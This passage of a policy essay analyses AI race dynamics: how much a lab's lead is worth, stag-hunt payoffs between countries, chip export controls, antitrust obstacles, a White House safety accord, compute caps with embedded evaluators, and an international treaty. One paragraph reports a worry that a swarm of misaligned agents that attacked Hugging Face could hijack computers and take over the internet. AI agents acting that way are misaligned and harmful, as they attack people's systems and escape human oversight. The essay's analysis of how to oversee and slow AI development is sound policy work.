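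We can learn even less from the experiment about companies. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind risked one only if their gamble worked, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit every lab. People played the game only in pairs, so their results can't show the effect of adding a competitor. Pham and colleagues ran it with three to five players, but these were AI models, and the patterns differed from model to model. I would conclude from the human results only that competitors may copy each other's caution as well as recklessness.

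### What a lead is worth

A careful lab with a lead can slow down to work on safety without falling behind, and it needs nobody's agreement to do so. In an essay for the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". The lab can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, which may not be long if everyone else is racing.

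This limit is tight because the best American labs are at most about three months apart and China is roughly four to nine months behind. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. No American lab can get that much time by using up its lead over the others. Even the whole American lead over China would probably be too short, although it would last somewhat longer if Chinese progress depends on copying.

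Using a lead to do safety work also shrinks it, so losing a few months to a slowdown is a problem only if those months are used up too early or without getting enough safety work done.

A lead also does little to reduce the danger if its holder would never use it to slow down, and there is little evidence on whether leading labs would. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a rare case of a leading lab slowing down without an accident to prompt it, whereas OpenAI's two pauses followed security failures. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but the company itself would judge that, and it has never had to keep the promise. Amodei also says Anthropic has made commercial sacrifices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.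 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the voluntary safety measures that several leading developers have adopted.

Amodei has another reason for wanting to lead, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A leading company has more influence over the others, but Amodei concedes that the method also works for a company that isn't ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's example leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. The objection to slowing down usually leaves out this drawback of staying ahead.

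### When to spend it

Stein-Perlman argues that time is worth more close to dangerous capabilities, which suggests saving the lead until then. Amodei likewise thinks a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In his view, studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he considers the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

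The two views are compatible if dangerous capabilities are now close. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If that timeline is right, a lab has little reason to keep saving its lead for later. Someone who expects dangerous models in five years could reasonably want to wait.

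But delaying a slowdown also has risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down only if safety is not too far behind capabilities. Once the gap is large, waiting for safety to catch up would cost the firm too much profit and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime, so it keeps racing. A lab that plans to slow down at the last moment might likewise no longer want to when the time comes. Carlsmith prefers standards that developers must meet at each new level of capability to relying entirely on one well-timed pause.

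Carlsmith also estimates how much a delay must reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation assumes a slowdown that binds everyone and has no side effects, so it leaves out any harm from a smaller lead.

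### The cost of having fewer labs

If more competitors make the race more dangerous, one response is to reduce their number. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress.

If there were fewer labs, they could agree on a slowdown more easily, but they would also hold more power. Carlsmith's main worries about restraint include concentrated power and centralized AI development, especially under an international regime. A single lab that uses up its lead by slowing down concentrates power less, because no one needs the authority to hold the others back. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics with a more ordinary concern, that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits.

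None of these race models accounts for what a dominant lab might do with its position. The teams in Armstrong's model care who wins, but the model leaves out the general public's preferences, and the labs in Gan's model maximize only their own payoffs. Even if a model correctly shows that two labs are less likely than five to cause an accident, it doesn't settle whether two would be better. Someone who fears abuse of power by one dominant lab as much as an accident should count part of the leader's lost advantage as a benefit of the slowdown.

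## How to tell whether the followers can be slowed as well

If a slowdown held back the followers as much as the leader, the leader would keep its full lead. Followers might agree to slow down because they fear the same catastrophe. Governments can also slow them without their agreement, for example by blocking chip sales to them.

### Whether a rival would want to slow down

Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries in which one government thinks humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if its own country builds superintelligence first, and a 60% chance if the rival does. If neither country rushes, the risk is 10%, and the resulting world is a compromise between what the two want.

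Carlsmith puts no value on the political outcomes, so the following values are only an illustration. Count a victory for your country as 1, a victory for the rival as 0.4, a compromise as 0.7 and extinction as 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Your expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| You hold back | 0.16 | 0.63 |

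You do better by rushing if the rival rushes and by holding back if it holds back, because rushing in that second case would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk. In a prisoner's dilemma, you would rush whatever the rival did. This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. If the rival sees its position the same way, the outcome is stable whether both countries rush or both hold back.

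With these payoffs, a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 57% likely to do the same. Being able to check on each other could therefore be enough to change what both countries do. Carlsmith also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that says its rival will never stop gives that rival a reason to keep going.

The result depends on how much the two sides dislike each other. If a victory for the rival is worth nothing to you and a compromise is worth 0.5, holding back together is worth 0.45 and rushing alone is still worth 0.50, so the same extinction risks produce a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent's warning that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins implies that he values a Chinese victory at close to zero.

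A government that doesn't believe in the risk is harder to slow. It will rush whatever the other side does or promises, though evidence of the danger might change its mind. It also has no reason to want a mutual slowdown, whereas both players in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome an enforceable deal.

In a 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues more broadly against assuming an arms race. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the world, including its builders, nobody gains by building it first, and only someone mistaken about the danger would try. Grace also thinks countries forgo valuable technologies more often than people suppose. For example, hardly any country pursues human cloning, although no explicit agreement between countries forbids it. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people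 a year worldwide.

These examples show that restraint does not always need a treaty. But any advantage from cloning would take a generation, while a better AI model earns money within weeks. Developers also can't be sure in advance which model will be dangerous, so the mistake Grace describes is easy to make.

### Slowing followers without their consent

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centers it needs. It can slow even an unwilling follower because the most advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate hearing that access to those chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic later wrote in a paper that export controls have helped give democracies a "substantial lead in compute". The company is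 not a neutral source, since it competes with Chinese labs and benefits from the controls.

The gap between Chinese and American models gives a rough measure of whether the chip controls work. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, so the controls have not stopped Chinese labs from following closely. The controls may still have kept those labs from catching up, since nobody can observe how they would have done with all the chips they wanted. Smuggling and cloud rental weaken the controls, and buyers and sellers have good reason to hide how much. One sign of a serious leak would be a Chinese training run too large for the chips the company could legally have obtained. Amodei seems to think the current rules are inadequate, because he is asking Congress for three more bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

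Only new or tighter controls can make up for a new slowdown, because the measured lead already includes the effect of existing controls. In the earlier example, a follower that depends on the leader for 40% of its progress gains 1.8 months from a three-month delay. An extra control would have to set the follower back 1.8 months over the same period to leave the lead unchanged.

Chip controls also do less against copying. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic urged Washington in July 2026 to tighten the controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. Fewer chips would make it harder to train on copied outputs, but would not stop anyone from collecting them. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, and the copying campaigns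 it has documented gained access through fraudulent accounts.

Better security for model weights prevents a follower from stealing a finished model and is useful even if nobody slows down. But a careful thief leaves no trace, so an absence of known thefts is little evidence that the security works. Limits on publishing go further by keeping research results from followers. Grace mentions the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues, who kept nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s, and suggests that a journal could certify a result and record who found it first without releasing the details. Such limits fail when researchers change jobs or when followers make the same discoveries themselves. They could also make the race between the leaders worse, since in Gan's model labs that publish everything immediately have no reason to race.

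Holding China back can also be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that it was running out of time to act. This risk is greatest when the controls work well, and it would grow if Washington used the extra time to race ahead instead of slowing down.

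### Why American labs can't simply agree on a pace

An American leader's closest followers are the other American labs, and they could in principle all agree to slow down together. But competitors who jointly hold back their products risk violating antitrust law, whatever their motive. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as an attempt to shield themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

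Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, expressed a similar personal opinion in September 2026. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together would protect them from challengers (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). This is a real difficulty with slowing the followers, because a rule that stops smaller labs from catching up protects the leaders' business even if its only purpose is safety. A cap that is the same for every lab is easier to defend, because it lets smaller labs grow until they reach it.

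Most of the antitrust experts on a November panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan before the companies carry it out. One expert, citing a Supreme Court decision, doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may be true of shared tests and standards, but an agreement to limit the pace of development is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. A law that sets the pace would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

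### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

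The Accord covers more of the frontier than one lab's promise would, and it includes xAI, which was absent from the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. But it is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In Gan's model the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. The audits could still make the race safer. If they led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers and shows how stylized the model is. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability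 of catastrophe would be about 4%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would speed up, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

The model doesn't test whether the audits would work. Even if they work, the Accord gives little reason to expect other labs to stay behind if the leader slowed down.

### Speed limits for every lab in one country

A national law can bind labs that would never slow down voluntarily, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about such laws than about international ones. In November Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research and would let a government agency extend the wait.

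The AI Futures Project estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it throughout. Lifland stresses that these are medians with wide uncertainty, and that the estimate for the longer period generously assumes a start in January 2027.

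If the rule delayed the best American labs by these amounts and Chinese labs depended on them for 40% of their progress, China would gain 1.2 months by the first milestone and 2.1 to 3 months by the second. Both gains are smaller than the estimated American lead of four to nine months. If Chinese labs didn't depend on American ones at all, China could gain up to five months, which is more than the low estimate of the lead.

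The rule could fail even if everyone follows it. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", whereas the estimate assumes that every small improvement triggers the wait. A company could upgrade its research models in many steps, each too small to count. If the models its researchers use kept improving quickly but rarely triggered the waiting period, the threshold would be too high.

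Lifland's group is more interested in capping the computing power each company may use for AI research. Amodei's alternative is to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, which requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough. To enforce a cap, officials mainly have to count chips and check how they are used. In Gan's model, letting every lab use at most 10% of its computing power for capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 52%. If only one lab follows the limit, the probability is 68%.

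A company might evade a cap on research computing by recording research as work for customers, but its chips would then be busier than its customer traffic could explain. Repealing the cap early is also dangerous, because companies may have built up a compute overhang, meaning extra computing power that they could quickly switch to research. A company that buys far more chips than the cap lets it use for research may be preparing for the cap to end.

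All these rules need inspectors. Amodei's first essay proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders such as the testing organization METR with roughly the same access as employees. They would report incidents, examine how a company trains its models and check that it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit them.

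Evaluators matter because a lab that secretly speeds up while the others comply improves its chance of winning, and rivals may break the rules merely because they suspect a lab of doing this. But evaluators can inspect only the projects they know about. Staff or chips they can't account for would be a warning sign, as would a company restricting their access just before an important training run.

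### Bringing in China

Domestic rules leave Chinese labs free to continue. Amodei therefore makes global coordination, where possible, the third step of his plan, while keeping export controls in place. These aims are in tension, because the United States would be asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back. If Washington were willing to relax the controls, though, it could offer to do so in return for inspections.

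The incident-alert system that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, which Amodei calls a hotline, doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. It could still help with the hardest case in the stag hunt, because a government that hears about real accidents may take the risk more seriously. Beijing's agreement to the hotline suggests that it worries about some AI dangers, but not that it would accept a slowdown. Bessent and Amodei are predicting what China would do, and a concrete offer with inspections on both sides would test their predictions. Beijing's willingness to discuss how to count chips and who would inspect them would be much better evidence of interest than a general statement in favor of safety.

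The AI Futures Project calls its preferred international slowdown Plan A. It uses the name Plan S for a draft treaty that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. The treaty's drafters accept that it would give up the American technological lead and some useful AI, and that inspections could expose sensitive information, but they think racing is more dangerous. If the talks fail, Plan B combines the slow advance that Lifland recommends with efforts to slow China down.

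A treaty could fail because a country refuses to join, runs a secret project or withdraws. Large chip purchases by a country that refused to join would be an early sign that it could undermine the treaty. Missing chips or unexplained electricity use could reveal a secret project, although such projects would be harder to detect if powerful models needed less computing power. As an unusual safeguard against withdrawal, Carlsmith mentions that countries could build their data centers in places that are easy to attack, so that they could stop each other if the agreement collapsed.

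### One year or many

Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI was basically impossible because autocracies would keep developing it. By September he thought democracies could slow down, but only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, a domestic slowdown can achieve much of what is needed if export controls help preserve that lead. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown of many years because it doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research.

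By the earlier formula, a follower that is six months behind and depends on the leader for 40% of its progress gains 7.2 months during a one-year delay. New controls would have to remove only a sixth of that gain to stop it from overtaking. During a five-year delay it gains 36 months, and the controls would have to remove five-sixths. Controls that slow China moderately could therefore be enough for Amodei's plan, though nearly the whole lead would be lost, but they wouldn't be enough for a slowdown of many years without Chinese consent.

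Pausing before any deal exists, as Lifland recommends, is risky. If the talks took six months, a six-month lead would shrink to 2.4 months on the same assumptions, leaving Washington in a weaker position if the talks failed. But in a stag hunt each side needs to believe that the other will hold back, and a pause that China can verify is stronger evidence than a promise. Pausing first makes most sense if China fears the technology as well as an American victory, because a China that feared only the victory would have little reason to stop while it was catching up.
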